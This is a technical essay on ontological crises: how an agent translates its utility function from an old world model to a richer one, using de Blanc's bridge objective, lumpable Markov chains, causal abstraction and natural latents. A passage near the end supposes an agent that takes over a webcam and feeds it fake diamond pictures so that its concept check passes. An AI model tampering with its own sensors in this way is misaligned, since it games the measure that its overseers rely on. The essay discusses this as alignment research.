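This version follows his text, where he requires A₀φ to be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ to be close to A₀. That makes sense because the sensors are the same in both models, so observations need no translation. His printed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ in place of A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in place of A₁φ⁻¹, and those products do not exist in general. In his example, φ⁻¹A₀ would multiply a 5 × 4 table by a 3 × 4 one.

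In the discussion thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why de Blanc used this divergence, since it is not symmetric and he gives no reason for choosing it. The asymmetry matters less than it may seem, because he always puts a model's own prediction first and the round trip second. His experiment shows that the infinite penalty has a larger effect.

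### Four cells become five

The agent in the experiment believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays in place if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to be at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc searched for the two maps by hill-climbing, which changes the table entries little by little as long as the objective improves. The search ended in several local optima. In the best of ten runs, φ sent the two ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, the second new cell to old cell 2, and the fourth to old cell 3. It split the middle cell between old cells 2 and 3, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496.

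The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as de Blanc had hoped. It depends only on φ, because ψ never appears in U(φ(s)). It doesn't depend on how the middle cell is split between old cells 2 and 3, because U is 0 at both. If the goal had been to stand in old cell 2, the middle cell would have had a utility of 0.503, and the agent would still have preferred new cell 2, with a utility of 1.

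De Blanc remarks that going to the other model and back nearly recovers the initial information. This is true for the ends, but an agent that starts in the middle cell of the new corridor returns there with probability 0.276, less than its probability of ending up in either neighbouring cell (0.360 and 0.355).

We can work out the objective from the tables he prints. The round trips through the old model add about 7.65 bits and those through the new model about 2.3, sensor terms included, so more than three quarters of the total comes from simulating the new model with the old one. For example, when the agent moves left from new cell 4, the old model correctly predicts old cell 2. ψ must then map that back to a new cell, and it gives the right one a probability of 0.270, which adds 1.89 bits.

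### The one-way condition

If we only want to translate utilities, we can leave out ψ and compare the predictions inside the old model. From a new state, we can let the new model predict the next state and translate the result, or translate the state first and let the old model predict. The one-way condition requires these to agree for every action x:

φT₁^x = T₀^xφ and A₁ = A₀φ.

If φ sends each new state to a single old state and meets this condition, then the new model started in s and the old model started in φ(s) give every sequence of observations the same probability, whatever actions the agent takes. This follows from applying the condition one step at a time.

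The two corridors can't pass this test. From the left end, three moves to the right reach the right end of the old corridor but not of the new one, so the models disagree about what the agent will see. An exact φ is possible only if the new model adds detail to the old one without contradicting its predictions. Agents often change models because the old one predicted badly, so in those cases we should expect some errors and choose the φ that makes them smallest.

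There are ten pairs of a new state and an action in the corridor. If φ sends the middle cell to old cell 2, the condition fails for two of them:

| New cell | Action | New model predicts, then φ translates | φ translates, then old model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | left | old cell 2 | old cell 1 |
| 2 | right | old cell 2 | old cell 3 |

If φ sends it to old cell 3 instead, the mirror images of these two pairs fail. The corridor is symmetric, so neither neighbour is the better choice, and this is why de Blanc's split is nearly even.

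The search split the cell because the logarithm in de Blanc's objective favours an even split, not because of the tie. If φ sent the middle cell entirely to old cell 2, the old model would predict that a move left leads to old cell 1. His ψ sends old cell 1 to new cell 1 with certainty, so the true next cell would have a probability of zero and the divergence would be infinite. If we instead measured each error by the amount of misplaced probability, the errors would add up to 2 for every split, including the two that send the cell entirely to one neighbour.

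### A hidden label

The one-way condition and de Blanc's objective differ most when the new model is richer. Suppose the agent was right about the four cells, but the new model adds a label to the corridor. The label has eight possible values, it never changes, and nothing the agent sees or does depends on it, so the new model has 32 states instead of 4.

The obvious bridge ignores the label. It meets the one-way condition exactly, because moving and then ignoring the label gives the same cell as ignoring the label and then moving, and the observations are also the same.

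De Blanc's objective penalizes the same φ by 192 bits. The round trip through the old model loses the label, so the best ψ assigns probability 1/8 to each of the label's eight values. This adds 3 bits to each of the 64 columns (32 states times two actions). The sensor terms and the round trip through the new model add nothing.

A different pair of maps can't avoid most of this penalty. After a move to the left, the old model can be in only three of its four cells, so ψ has three distributions to cover 24 possible new states. Even with the best allocation of those states, the total penalty for both actions would be more than 186 bits. If the label had 1,024 values, the obvious bridge would have a penalty of 10 bits for each of 8,192 columns, or 81,920 bits. As with the information distance, the penalty per state is the logarithm of the number of realisers.

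A penalty that was the same for every map would do no harm, but this one can change the choice. Suppose that the old model describes a machine as faulty or sound, and nothing ever changes its condition. The agent's only evidence is a warning light, which is on 60 per cent of the time if the machine is faulty and 40 per cent if it is sound. The new model has eight internal configurations, of which one is faulty and seven are sound. We compare the right map with one that also sends three of the sound configurations to "faulty":

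| Map | Round trips through the old model | Round trips through the new model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One faulty, seven sound | 19.65 | 0 | 19.65 |
| Four faulty, four sound | 16.35 | 0.07 | 16.42 |

These figures include the sensor terms, and the wrong map's total is about 3 bits lower. If φ sends n configurations to the same old state, recovering them adds n log₂ n bits, and the sum of these terms over the old states is smallest when the groups are equal in size. The three errors about the light add only 0.35 bits, because the light is unreliable. If it were right 90 per cent of the time, those errors would add more than 7 bits and the right map would have the lower total. The one-way condition favours the right map in both cases, because that map makes no errors.

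### What the reverse map adds

The reverse map helps rule out bridges that drop too much information. In the example of the laboratory whose air had always been breathable, the old model might include a state for bad air but no way for any action to change the air, and the agent might have no oxygen meter. The new model adds that running a pump removes the air. A map that always returns "breathable" meets the one-way condition exactly, because in the old model good air stays good. A map based on the oxygen level violates the condition whenever the agent runs the pump.

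De Blanc's objective gives the constant map an infinite penalty, because the round trip through the new model starts from each old state, including the one with bad air, and with this φ it can only return "breathable". But the objective would still accept a map that reads "breathable" off some unchanging label, because that matches the old model's mistaken assumption that the air never changes. Adding an oxygen meter would help more, since A₁ = A₀φ would then tie "breathable" to something the agent can observe.

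Keeping only the round trip through the new model is not enough, because it tests φ on too few states. In the corridor with the label, let ψ send each old cell to the same cell with label 1. Then φ only has to be right on the 4 states with label 1 and can send the other 28 anywhere without penalty, whereas the one-way condition requires φ to be right on all 32.

We can use ψ better by requiring it to satisfy a one-way condition of its own, T₁^xψ = ψT₀^x for each action and A₁ψ = A₀. In the labelled corridor, let ψ spread each old cell evenly over the eight labels. Moving and then spreading gives the same cell and the same even spread of labels as spreading and then moving, so the condition holds exactly and the label adds no penalty. The 192 bits arise only because de Blanc's round trip must recover the particular label the agent started with. Probabilists call chains linked by a stochastic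 map in this way intertwined, and *Coupling Markov chains with a common image chain* (2026) discusses this and other relations between two chains. If we also require φψ to return every old state to itself, each old state must have at least one realiser, which excludes the constant map.

### Lumpable Markov chains

The one-way condition predates the problem of bridges. A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. If we merge some of its states, the merged process usually loses this property, because its history can help reveal which of the original states the chain is in. *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) calls a chain lumpable under a map that merges its states if the merged process is still a Markov chain.

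In *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016) take the test for lumpability from a theorem by Kemeny and Snell. A chain is lumpable if and only if, for any two groups, all states in the first have the same total probability of moving to the second. They also describe the general case, in which a coarse description of a detailed system has its own laws if moving forward in time and then coarse-graining gives the same result as coarse-graining and then moving forward. For a single action, this condition is φT₁ = T₀φ.

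Suppose that one of the 100 particles in the box, chosen at random, flips at every step. If k particles are up, the number up falls by one with probability k/100 and otherwise rises by one. This is true of every list with k particles up, so the chain is lumpable. Twice the number of ups among the first fifty particles changes by two or stays the same at each step. A bridge that used this number as its count would break the condition, although its counts would often be nearly right.

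The rules of motion still don't single out the number of ups. For any list of 100 bits, let φ count the particles whose state differs from the list. When this count is k, it falls by one with probability k/100, just as the number of ups does. There are 2^100 such lists, so at least 2^100 maps satisfy φT₁ = T₀φ. One of them counts the ups and another counts the downs. A preference for simple maps leaves mainly these two, since a typical list takes about 100 bits to describe. But if the agent can see a lamp that is on when more than half of the particles are up, only the map that counts the ups, out of these 2^100, also satisfies A₁ = A₀φ. Observations can therefore distinguish a good bridge from its opposite, which neither K(old|new) nor E could do.

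If φ meets the one-way condition and every old state has a realiser, the round trip through the new model is exact for any choice of realisers, so there is no need to optimise ψ. This follows from a result on lumpability. *Open Systems* (2020) proves that a continuous-time chain is lumpable if and only if φT₁ψ is the same for every ψ that sends each old state to some mixture of its own realisers, and the same argument works for discrete-time chains. Changing the choice of realisers would also expose the errors of the φ that was right only for label 1.

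*A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities* (Romanello, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of lumpability, which it calls ordinary, with exact lumpability. Ordinary lumpability restricts the rates at which states in a group move to other groups. Exact lumpability restricts the rates at which the process enters each state of a group, and it guarantees that all the states in a group are equally likely in the long run. A ψ that spreads each old state evenly over its realisers assumes this equal likelihood. The labelled corridor meets both conditions. Romanello and colleagues point out that putting all states into one group always passes the ordinary test, and they call the result useless because performance measures usually differ from state to state. A bridge has to pass a stricter test. T₀ is already given, so the merged process must follow the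 old model's law, not just some law of its own.

An exact fit is rare. *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (2022) notes that for a given map the lumpable chains form a null set, so a chain with randomly chosen probabilities is almost certainly not lumpable under that map. In the box, the exact fit fails if just one particle flips twice as often as the others. When 50 particles are up, the probability that this number falls is then 51/101 if the faster particle is up and 50/101 if it is down.

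Atay and colleagues suggest measuring how badly a map fails by the largest difference between the two routes over all states of interest. For the middle cell of the corridor, this measure favours an even split, which halves the worst error. They also use the average information, in bits, that the current detailed state adds about the next coarse state when the current coarse state is already known. If it adds none, the merged process is a Markov chain.

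Atay and colleagues derive this quantity by dividing the information that a detailed state carries about the next detailed state into four parts. In the labelled corridor, if all eight labels are equally likely, the part that measures failure is zero. The label's 3 bits all fall into a different part, which they describe as irrelevant to the coarse dynamics. De Blanc's objective adds these 3 bits per column. The measure of failure also has limits, since it depends on how often each state occurs and tests the merged process against that process's own laws instead of the old model's.

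For an agent with actions, *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) applies the condition to each action separately and allows the probabilities to differ by up to a chosen ε. In the box with one unusual particle, the probabilities differ by 1/101, so an ε of 0.01 is enough. The paper's algorithm starts with a few large groups of states and keeps splitting any group whose states behave too differently, until no such group is left.

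We can run this algorithm on the two new corridors with ε = 0, starting from three groups: the left end, the right end and everything else. In the labelled corridor it splits the third group once, because some of its states reach the left end after one move and others don't. It stops with four groups of eight states. This is the bridge that ignores the label, and the algorithm finds it without being given the old model. In the corridor of five cells it keeps splitting until every cell is on its own, which confirms that no exact coarse-graining of the five cells respects what the agent sees.

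Computer scientists call the exact version of this condition a bisimulation. De Blanc uses the same word for his own criterion, which is stricter, since the labelled corridor is bisimilar to the plain one but still has a penalty of 192 bits. He leaves open what to do when the agent's motors change. Homomorphisms between decision processes are a natural place to start because they map state-action pairs instead of states alone. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) shows that they reduce to ordinary bisimulation if every action keeps its name, as in de Blanc's models.

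### Maps between causal models

A causal model consists of variables and equations that determine each variable from the others and from random noise. To model an intervention, we replace a variable's equation with a fixed value. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) defines when a coarse causal model agrees with a detailed one. It uses one map for the variables, which corresponds to φ, and another for the interventions. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention, intervening in the detailed model and translating the outcome gives the same probabilities as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the coarse model. De Blanc's agent has the same actions in both models, so it would not need the map for interventions.

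The condition applies in one direction only and does not penalise unused detail. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that dropping a variable gives an exact transformation if the variable affects no other or, in a model without feedback, if nobody intervenes on it. The hidden label affects no other variable, and nobody intervenes on it.

Their example of a failure is total cholesterol. Doctors used to treat it as one cause of heart disease, but experiments that raised it with different diets gave contradictory results. The total includes both LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the disease, so two diets can raise it by the same amount and change the risk in opposite directions. Grouping patients by total cholesterol fails the lumpability condition because patients in the same group can have different futures.

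The definition also accepts maps that it should reject. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example with two unrelated models, each certain to be in one particular state, where the only allowed intervention is doing nothing. If each map sends everything to the other model's one state, each model is an exact transformation of the other. Similarly, the constant map succeeded in the laboratory because no action in the old model could test it. The problem also arises in less extreme cases when there are few interventions to compare. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an example in which several counterintuitive maps all qualify.

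Beckers and Halpern tighten the definition in several steps. The match has to hold for every probability distribution over the detailed model's noise, so that a convenient choice of distribution can't hide a difference. The map between states has to determine the map between interventions, because otherwise we could pair up interventions in whatever way makes the models agree. The map between states must also reach every coarse state. Beckers and Halpern show why by adding a switch to a model, where one position of the switch turns on arbitrary new behaviour, and choosing a map that never reaches that position. Without the requirement, the enlarged model would count as an abstraction of the original, although it is more detailed. For a bridge, the requirement means that every old state needs a realiser, which excludes constant maps without penalising the new model's extra detail. Requiring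 this would be a mistake for the dowser's theory, though, because something in the mine would have to count as a spirit.

In the strongest version, the coarse model must cover all interventions on its own variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) explains that these interventions matter most because access to all of them lets us identify the whole causal model. An agent that can only move left and right gets much less information. Even in the strongest version, several maps may qualify, and Rubenstein and colleagues say they have no criterion for choosing between exact transformations. One candidate is the complexity of the map, as in the two-part score.

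The condition can also fail when the map is correct. Beckers and Halpern describe an object near the Earth's surface by its mass, velocity and height, and use a coarse model that records only its kinetic and potential energy. The map uses the standard formulas, ½mv² and 9.81mh. If we change only the mass, both energies change, but no intervention in the coarse model corresponds to this. They restore the match by allowing only interventions that set all three quantities at once.

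An agent that valued kinetic energy would not need this restriction. It could compute ½mv² for any state of the new model and make its predictions in the new model, without using the old one. The one-way condition tests the old model's laws together with φ, so if it fails, we still have to find out which of them is wrong.

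## When an old concept is guaranteed to be a function of the new ones

All the tests so far compare two existing models. When programmers choose a utility function, the richer model usually doesn't exist yet, and they want to know which of their concepts will still have a meaning in it. John Wentworth and David Lorell study this question in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions but explain them with different variables, and ask when Alice can be sure that a variable in her model is a function of the variables in Bob's, whatever model Bob has. For a bridge, Alice has the old model and Bob has the new one.

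The variables in question are latent, which means that the model uses them to explain the data but the data do not contain them. The data have at least two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as measurements from two places or two times. Both agents have to divide the data in the same way and give every possible outcome the same probability. A latent variable Λ can then meet either of two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Λ therefore accounts for all the dependence between the parts.
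- **Redundancy.** We can compute Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and two distant chunks share almost no other information.

### The theorem

If a variable Λ in the new model meets the mediation condition and a variable Λ′ in the old model meets the redundancy condition, then Λ′ is a function of Λ.

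This is because X₁ and X₂ are independent once we fix a value of Λ. The value of Λ′ computed from X₁ is then independent of the value computed from X₂. But the two values are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it never varies. So Λ′ has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

The conditions rarely hold exactly, so the theorem has a version with errors in bits. The conditional entropy H(Λ′|Λ) is the average uncertainty about Λ′ that remains when we know Λ, and it is zero if Λ′ is a function of Λ. Let ε be the average information that X₁ gives about X₂ when we already know Λ, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be H(Λ′|X₁) and H(Λ′|X₂). Then

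H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε + ε₁ + ε₂.

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates the theorem with mutual information, which makes the bound easy to derive. If we know Λ and then look at X₁, at most ε₁ bits of uncertainty about Λ′ remain. The bits that X₁ removed consist of at most ε bits of information about X₂ and at most ε₂ bits about the part of Λ′ that X₂ leaves open.

### A coin in two batches

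*Natural Latents* considers a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias, Λ, mediates exactly between the two batches because the flips are independent once we know it. Λ′ is the majority result in the first batch. The first batch determines it exactly, and the second batch nearly does.

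The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. Most of this comes from the 6 per cent of coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of a half, for which the first majority is almost equally likely to be heads or tails. Wentworth and Lorell count the larger of the two redundancy errors twice, which gives a bound of about 0.12 bits. Keeping the errors separate gives a bound of 0.058 bits, because ε and ε₁ are both zero. The actual uncertainty about the majority, given the bias, is about 0.041 bits, and the best guess is wrong for about 1.3 per cent of coins.

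The majority is nearly a function of the bias, but the bias is far from being a function of the majority. If most flips were heads, the bias could be anywhere from about a half to 1. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for less than one of those bits, so it does not mediate between the batches.

The small error is also an average over the coins Carol expects to see. If an agent made its own coins and chose a bias of exactly a half, knowing the bias would leave a full bit of uncertainty about the majority. The same applies to a bridge, because an agent that plans can bring about states to which both models gave very low probability, and the theorem allows the old variable to be badly undetermined in those states.

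### Why the conditions are necessary

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose Alice's variable mediates between X₁ and X₂, and she wants a guarantee that it is a function of any mediating variable Bob might use. Bob could use X₁, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂. These two requirements are the redundancy condition, so only natural latents have this guarantee.

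The proof assumes that Alice's variable mediates. One reader pointed out that this assumption is necessary, because a constant is a function of every variable Bob could choose. The same reader objected that the diagram summarising the theorem omits the assumption and the words "for every Bob", though the paper's text includes both. An early reply defended the diagram by explaining the other half of the theorem.

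The old variable needs only redundancy for a one-way guarantee. Requiring it to mediate as well excludes trivial variables such as a constant, which have caused problems for several other ways of judging a bridge. Redundancy over two parts of the data is enough, even if the data has many more parts, provided that the new variable mediates between those two. One part is too few, because the proof compares two separate computations of Λ′.

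A concept can also survive a change of model without being a natural latent. Suppose that both agents can see the box of 100 particles, that each particle is up or down at random, and that X₁ and X₂ are the two halves of the box. The total number up has an entropy of about 4.4 bits, and knowing one half still leaves about 3.9 bits of uncertainty. Since the halves are independent, Bob's mediator could be a constant, and the total is not a function of a constant. But if Bob's model lists every particle, he can compute the total by counting. The guarantee has to hold for every model that Bob might have, so it excludes concepts that his actual model preserves perfectly.

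Dividing the data by time gives a different result. Suppose pairs of particles swap states at random, which keeps the total fixed, and let X₁ and X₂ be the lists of all the particles' states at the start and after many swaps. Each list determines the total, and the lists are almost independent given the total, so the total is very nearly a natural latent. *Natural Latents* suggests that the same should hold in any Markov chain where one part of the state stays fixed for a long time while the rest becomes nearly independent of its starting value.

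### Building the function

The proof indicates how to build the bridge for a single concept. Alice already has a rule f₁ that computes Λ′ from X₁. For any value of Λ, we use the new model to get the probabilities of X₁, apply f₁ to the outcomes, and take the most likely result. Given the new model, a program for this bridge needs little more than f₁, although it might run for a very long time. The rule also determines the direction of the concept. For example, the number of particles up and the number down are equally natural concepts, but the bridge gives the number up if that is what f₁ computes.

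A bridge built like this depends heavily on the data. Suppose X₁ is the picture from a webcam, X₂ is the reading of a hardness tester, and Λ′ is whether there is a diamond on the table. If the agent takes over the webcam and feeds it pictures of diamonds, f₁ outputs "diamond" for the new state. Both models may give such states almost no probability, in which case the states add almost nothing to H(Λ′|Λ). Computing Λ′ from X₂ as well would expose the problem, because the hardness reading would not indicate a diamond. A bridge should therefore compare the two results in every state the agent considers, and treat a disagreement as a sign that the old concept no longer applies.

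The conditions may also be too strict for much of what people value. One commenter noted that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't reveal, even approximately. The same commenter saw a practical benefit for concepts that do meet the conditions, because an AI could learn more about the world and people could then read their concept off the AI's internal variable without seeing the data themselves.

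### The version for strings

Wentworth and Lorell also give a Kolmogorov complexity version of the theorem, which replaces the random variables with individual strings x₁, x₂ and so on. Each string is a data point, and a fixed program produces it from a string shared by all the data points and a short private string of its own.

- **Λ carries everything that the data points share.** Λ together with all the private strings is about as short as the shortest description of the whole data set.
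- **Λ′ carries only what every data point contains.** For each data point taken alone, Λ′ together with its private string is about as short as the shortest description of that data point.

If both conditions hold, K(Λ′|Λ) is small, at most a constant multiple of the two errors plus the logarithm of the complexity of the data. The proof has the same form as before. A short program can recover Λ′ from any one data point, the data points are independent given Λ, and complexities satisfy the same inequalities as entropies up to logarithmic terms.

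Take again the two random 1,000-bit strings that begin with the same 300 bits, and call those 300 bits s. The shortest description of both strings together takes about 1,700 bits. Here are three candidates for the shared string:

| Shared string | Bits to describe both | Bits to describe the second alone | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 300 bits of s | 1,700 | 1,000 | both |
| The whole first string | 1,700 | 1,700 | carries everything shared |
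| The first 100 bits of s | 1,900 | 1,000 | carries only what is shared |

Let Λ be the whole first string and Λ′ the first 100 bits of s. A short program cuts Λ′ out of Λ, so K(Λ′|Λ) is a small constant, as the theorem requires. Recovering Λ from Λ′ takes the other 900 bits, so the information distance between them is about 900. The guarantee holds in only one direction, as it does for a bridge.

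If both variables meet both conditions, the theorem applies in each direction, so K(Λ′|Λ), K(Λ|Λ′) and the information distance are all small. In the example, any variable that meets both conditions must contain the same information as s, up to a few bits.

The version for strings was developed for this two-way case. A customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those, and the bartender brings the right thing, though the two have never discussed categories. If each of them looks for groups of drinks in which a single string captures everything the members share, and the groups have nothing in common with each other, they will find the same groups and nearly equivalent strings. The argument assumes that both already divide the scene into the same individual drinks, which Wentworth and Lorell consider their worst simplification. It also assumes that both have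 the same background knowledge. The customer and bartender can use different universal computers, but the errors then grow by the length of the program that simulates one computer on the other.

A reviewer of the result wanted rigorous examples, or at least a proof that such strings exist. The reviewer suggested choosing a complex program Λ that halts on every input, running it on long random strings, and using the outputs as data points, and thought Λ would then probably be a natural latent. This works for the two strings that begin with s, where the program puts s in front of its input, but it doesn't work for every program. Suppose Λ contains a table of 1,024 random bits, and the program copies its input and adds the table entry that the first ten bits of the input select. Each output then reveals only one bit of the table, so no single data point determines Λ. The construction also needs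 every output to reveal the whole of Λ.

The reviewer also argued that real categories depend partly on what an agent values, because some features matter more for its decisions. A definition based only on compression leaves out this dependence, which U supplies in a bridge.

### When the new theory predicts better

The theorem requires both agents to make the same predictions, but a new model usually replaces an old one because it predicts better. The theorem doesn't apply to de Blanc's two corridors, for example. But *Natural Latents* requires agreement only about the two parts of the data. If an old theory was right about those parts, and the new theory has variables that explain all the dependence between them, the old theory's natural latent over them will be a function of those variables, however much the theories disagree elsewhere. This condition is reasonable for Newtonian physics,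 which still predicts many measurements correctly, but the theorem helps less with a concept for which the old predictions were only approximately right.

Small disagreements can be enough to break the theorem. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that takes a million random bits, X₁, and outputs a million bits, X₂. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2^(−50), so the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. For Alice the million-bit message is a natural latent, and for Bob an empty variable is one, both with errors of around a billionth of a bit. Alice's latent therefore contains a million bits that Bob's does not.

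A partial fix in the post is to build a different latent variable by resampling each part of the data from its probabilities given the other parts. The two agents' variables still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the data. A similar bound holds in general, though it gets worse as the number of parts grows.

Some commenters doubted that this needed repairing. One argued that a short paper with one decisive experiment can make neuroscientists choose between two theories of the brain and reorganise all their concepts, so it would be odd to demand that the concepts stay the same. Another suggested that a sensible agent would keep the two hypotheses about the channel separate, each with its own variables, instead of looking for one variable that covers the mixture. An agent with a utility function defined in the old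 terms could do the same, but it would then need a bridge from each hypothesis to those terms.

Wentworth and Lorell regard the string version of the theorem as one way around the problem. A commenter objected that both agents still have to describe the same data in that version. The string version doesn't compare predictions, but worse predictions lead to longer descriptions. If an old theory takes 2,000 bits more than necessary to describe a data point, its error is 2,000 bits, and the theorem gives no useful limit on a concept with a complexity of 500 bits.

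### How natural a variable can be

In June 2026, *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* connected the two conditions to older work. In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner measured what two variables share by the largest variable we can compute from either one alone. In 1975, Aaron Wyner used the least information a variable must carry to make them independent. The first quantity is never larger than the mutual information, and the second is never smaller. An exact natural latent that explains X₁ and X₂ exists only if all three are equal.

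A little noise breaks this equality. If X₂ copies a random bit X₁, both classical measures give 1 bit. If we replace X₂ with a fresh random bit one time in a hundred, the mutual information falls to 0.955 bits, but the largest variable that we can compute with certainty from either part alone carries 0 bits. If we instead flip X₂ 10 per cent of the time, that variable still carries 0 bits, while the mutual information is 0.531 bits and Wyner's common information is 0.873 bits.

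*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* followed in July 2026 and calculates the smallest possible errors when X₁ and X₂ have a joint normal distribution. It measures redundancy error as the information the second part adds about the variable once we know the first. As the correlation approaches 1, a variable that mediates exactly has a redundancy error of at least half a bit for each part. If we allow some mediation error, we can reduce the larger of the two errors to about a fifth of a bit, but no lower. The redundancy error for Carol's coin is also half a bit, however long the batches are, because the second batch doubles her data and so halves the variance of her estimate of the bias.

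These limits apply when a single variable must meet both conditions, as the two-way guarantee requires. The one-way guarantee only requires the new variable to mediate and the old one to be redundant, which is far easier. The coin's bias and its majority met these requirements with an error of 0.058 bits.

An earlier definition also allowed latent variables that contain random noise of their own, which makes them easier to test for in data but gives a weaker guarantee. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* claimed in August 2025 that whenever such a variable exists, a noise-free one with comparable error also exists. One step of the proof was wrong, and a new proof appeared in August 2026.

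### Compressing two models together

A related proposal looks for shared concepts in the models themselves. Judged by its predictions alone, a world model is a black box, and its shortest program need not contain anything we would recognise as a concept. With several models we can look for computations that they have in common. The proposal treats each model as a function from observations to predictions, and writes two models as

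f₁(x) = g₁(h(x)) and f₂(x) = g₂(h(x)).

The common part h might form beliefs about strawberries, while g₁ and g₂ turn those beliefs into each agent's own predictions. The split counts as good if K(h) + K(g₁) + K(g₂) is about equal to the joint complexity of the two models. With more models, the same rule applies to a network of functions.

The geologist's map and the atomic survey of the mine together have a complexity of about 10,002,000 bits. An ideal split would divide this into a common part of 998,000 bits, 2,000 bits for the map alone and 9,002,000 for the survey alone. The map's separate part has length K(old|new) and the survey's has length K(new|old), so the information distance is the larger of the two, 9,002,000 bits.

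But the rule by itself doesn't select this split. We could put both models into h and let g₁ and g₂ pick out one set of predictions each, and the total would be the same up to a constant. This is the same loophole as using the whole first string for Λ. We can close it by adding the other condition, that h and g₁ together be about as short as the shortest program for f₁ alone, and likewise for f₂. In information theory, the Gray-Wyner network, which sends one common message and two private ones to two receivers, involves the same trade-off. *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network* (De Andrade, Harell and Bajić, 2026) applies it to computer vision, with a trainable three-channel codec that separates what several tasks share from what each needs alone.

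A split that meets both conditions may not exist. For example, the random line and the random point on it have no shared string that contains their mutual information. We could take the whole line as the common part and add 100 bits for the point, but that meets the first condition and not the second.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, introduced in *Condensation*, also explains latent variables through efficient coding. According to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (March 2026), the theory provides measures for choosing between models with different latent variables, and conditions under which two agents will arrive at the same ones. Like the two-way version of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, it is about agents whose concepts match, whereas a bridge needs only the old concepts to be functions of the new ones.

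## When the map from new to old is not enough

A bridge can recover every old concept exactly and still leave the agent with open questions, because the new model contains distinctions that the programmers never considered, some of which may matter. The agent may also have to act on a description that omits these distinctions, or find that an old concept matches nothing in the new model. All of these problems have been taken as reasons to look at the reverse direction, from old to new.

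### Distinctions the bridge ignores

If φ sends two new states to the same old state, U(φ(s)) is the same for both, so the agent is indifferent between them. In the box of 100 particles this indifference is right, since the programmers cared only about how many were up. But they chose U before they knew what a later model would distinguish, and might have cared about some of those differences.

The bridge that defines "carbon atom" as "nucleus with six protons" treats carbon-12 and carbon-14 alike. Carbon-14 forms the same kind of bonds but is heavier, because it has two extra neutrons. Programmers who knew only atomic physics could not have had an opinion on whether a lump of carbon-14 counts as diamond.

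Comparing predictions helps a little. Half of any sample of carbon-14 decays into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The old model has no radioactive decay, so the one-way condition fails slightly for every state that contains carbon-14, a sign that the old concept fits badly there. Carbon-13 is stable and its chemistry is almost the same as that of carbon-12, so the condition holds almost exactly for carbon-13. Comparing predictions could not reveal whether the programmers would have cared about the difference between carbon-12 and carbon-13.

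Chimpanzees raise the same problem for a more important concept, personhood. Suppose the old model divides animals into persons and non-persons, and the new one describes brain regions and mental abilities. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but with a smaller frontal cortex. They have empathy and can plan towards a goal, but lack recursive language. We could know all of this and still disagree about whether the value we place on persons extends to them. A bridge has to return something for a chimpanzee, so whoever writes it decides a moral question, perhaps without noticing. A probabilistic bridge doesn't avoid the decision. If it returns "person" with probability one half, and U gives non-persons no value, a chimpanzee gets half the value of a person.

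K(new|old) counts the new distinctions, but the count is a poor guide to their importance. About 1.1 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-13, so recording which atoms in a gram of diamond are carbon-13 takes about 4 × 10^21 bits, while recording whether chimpanzees have recursive language takes one bit. Also, neither model contains what the programmers would have thought about carbon-14, so comparing the models cannot reveal it.

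The reverse direction is more useful as a source of questions. For each old state that U values, the agent can look for short rules that split that state's realisers into large groups, such as "has six neutrons", and ask the programmers whether the difference matters. Until they answer, it can stick to the clear cases, such as diamonds made of carbon-12. But the agent also has to find the programmers in its new model. If it defines programmers in terms of carbon atoms, and the new model contains only quantum fields, it needs a bridge to identify them before it can ask them anything.

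### Choosing a state to bring about

An agent that plans in the new model doesn't need a map ψ from old states to new ones, even though it can only bring about "50 particles up" by producing one particular list. It predicts where each action would lead and takes the action whose outcome has the highest translated utility.

Finding a good plan can still be hard. Suppose the old model records only whether a safe is open, and the new model includes the 20 digits of its combination. A short program can find the right combination by trying every one, so a suitable realiser has low complexity given φ and a description of the lock. At a billion attempts a second, the search could take about 3,200 years. Conditional complexity doesn't count running time in either direction, so it doesn't reflect this difficulty.

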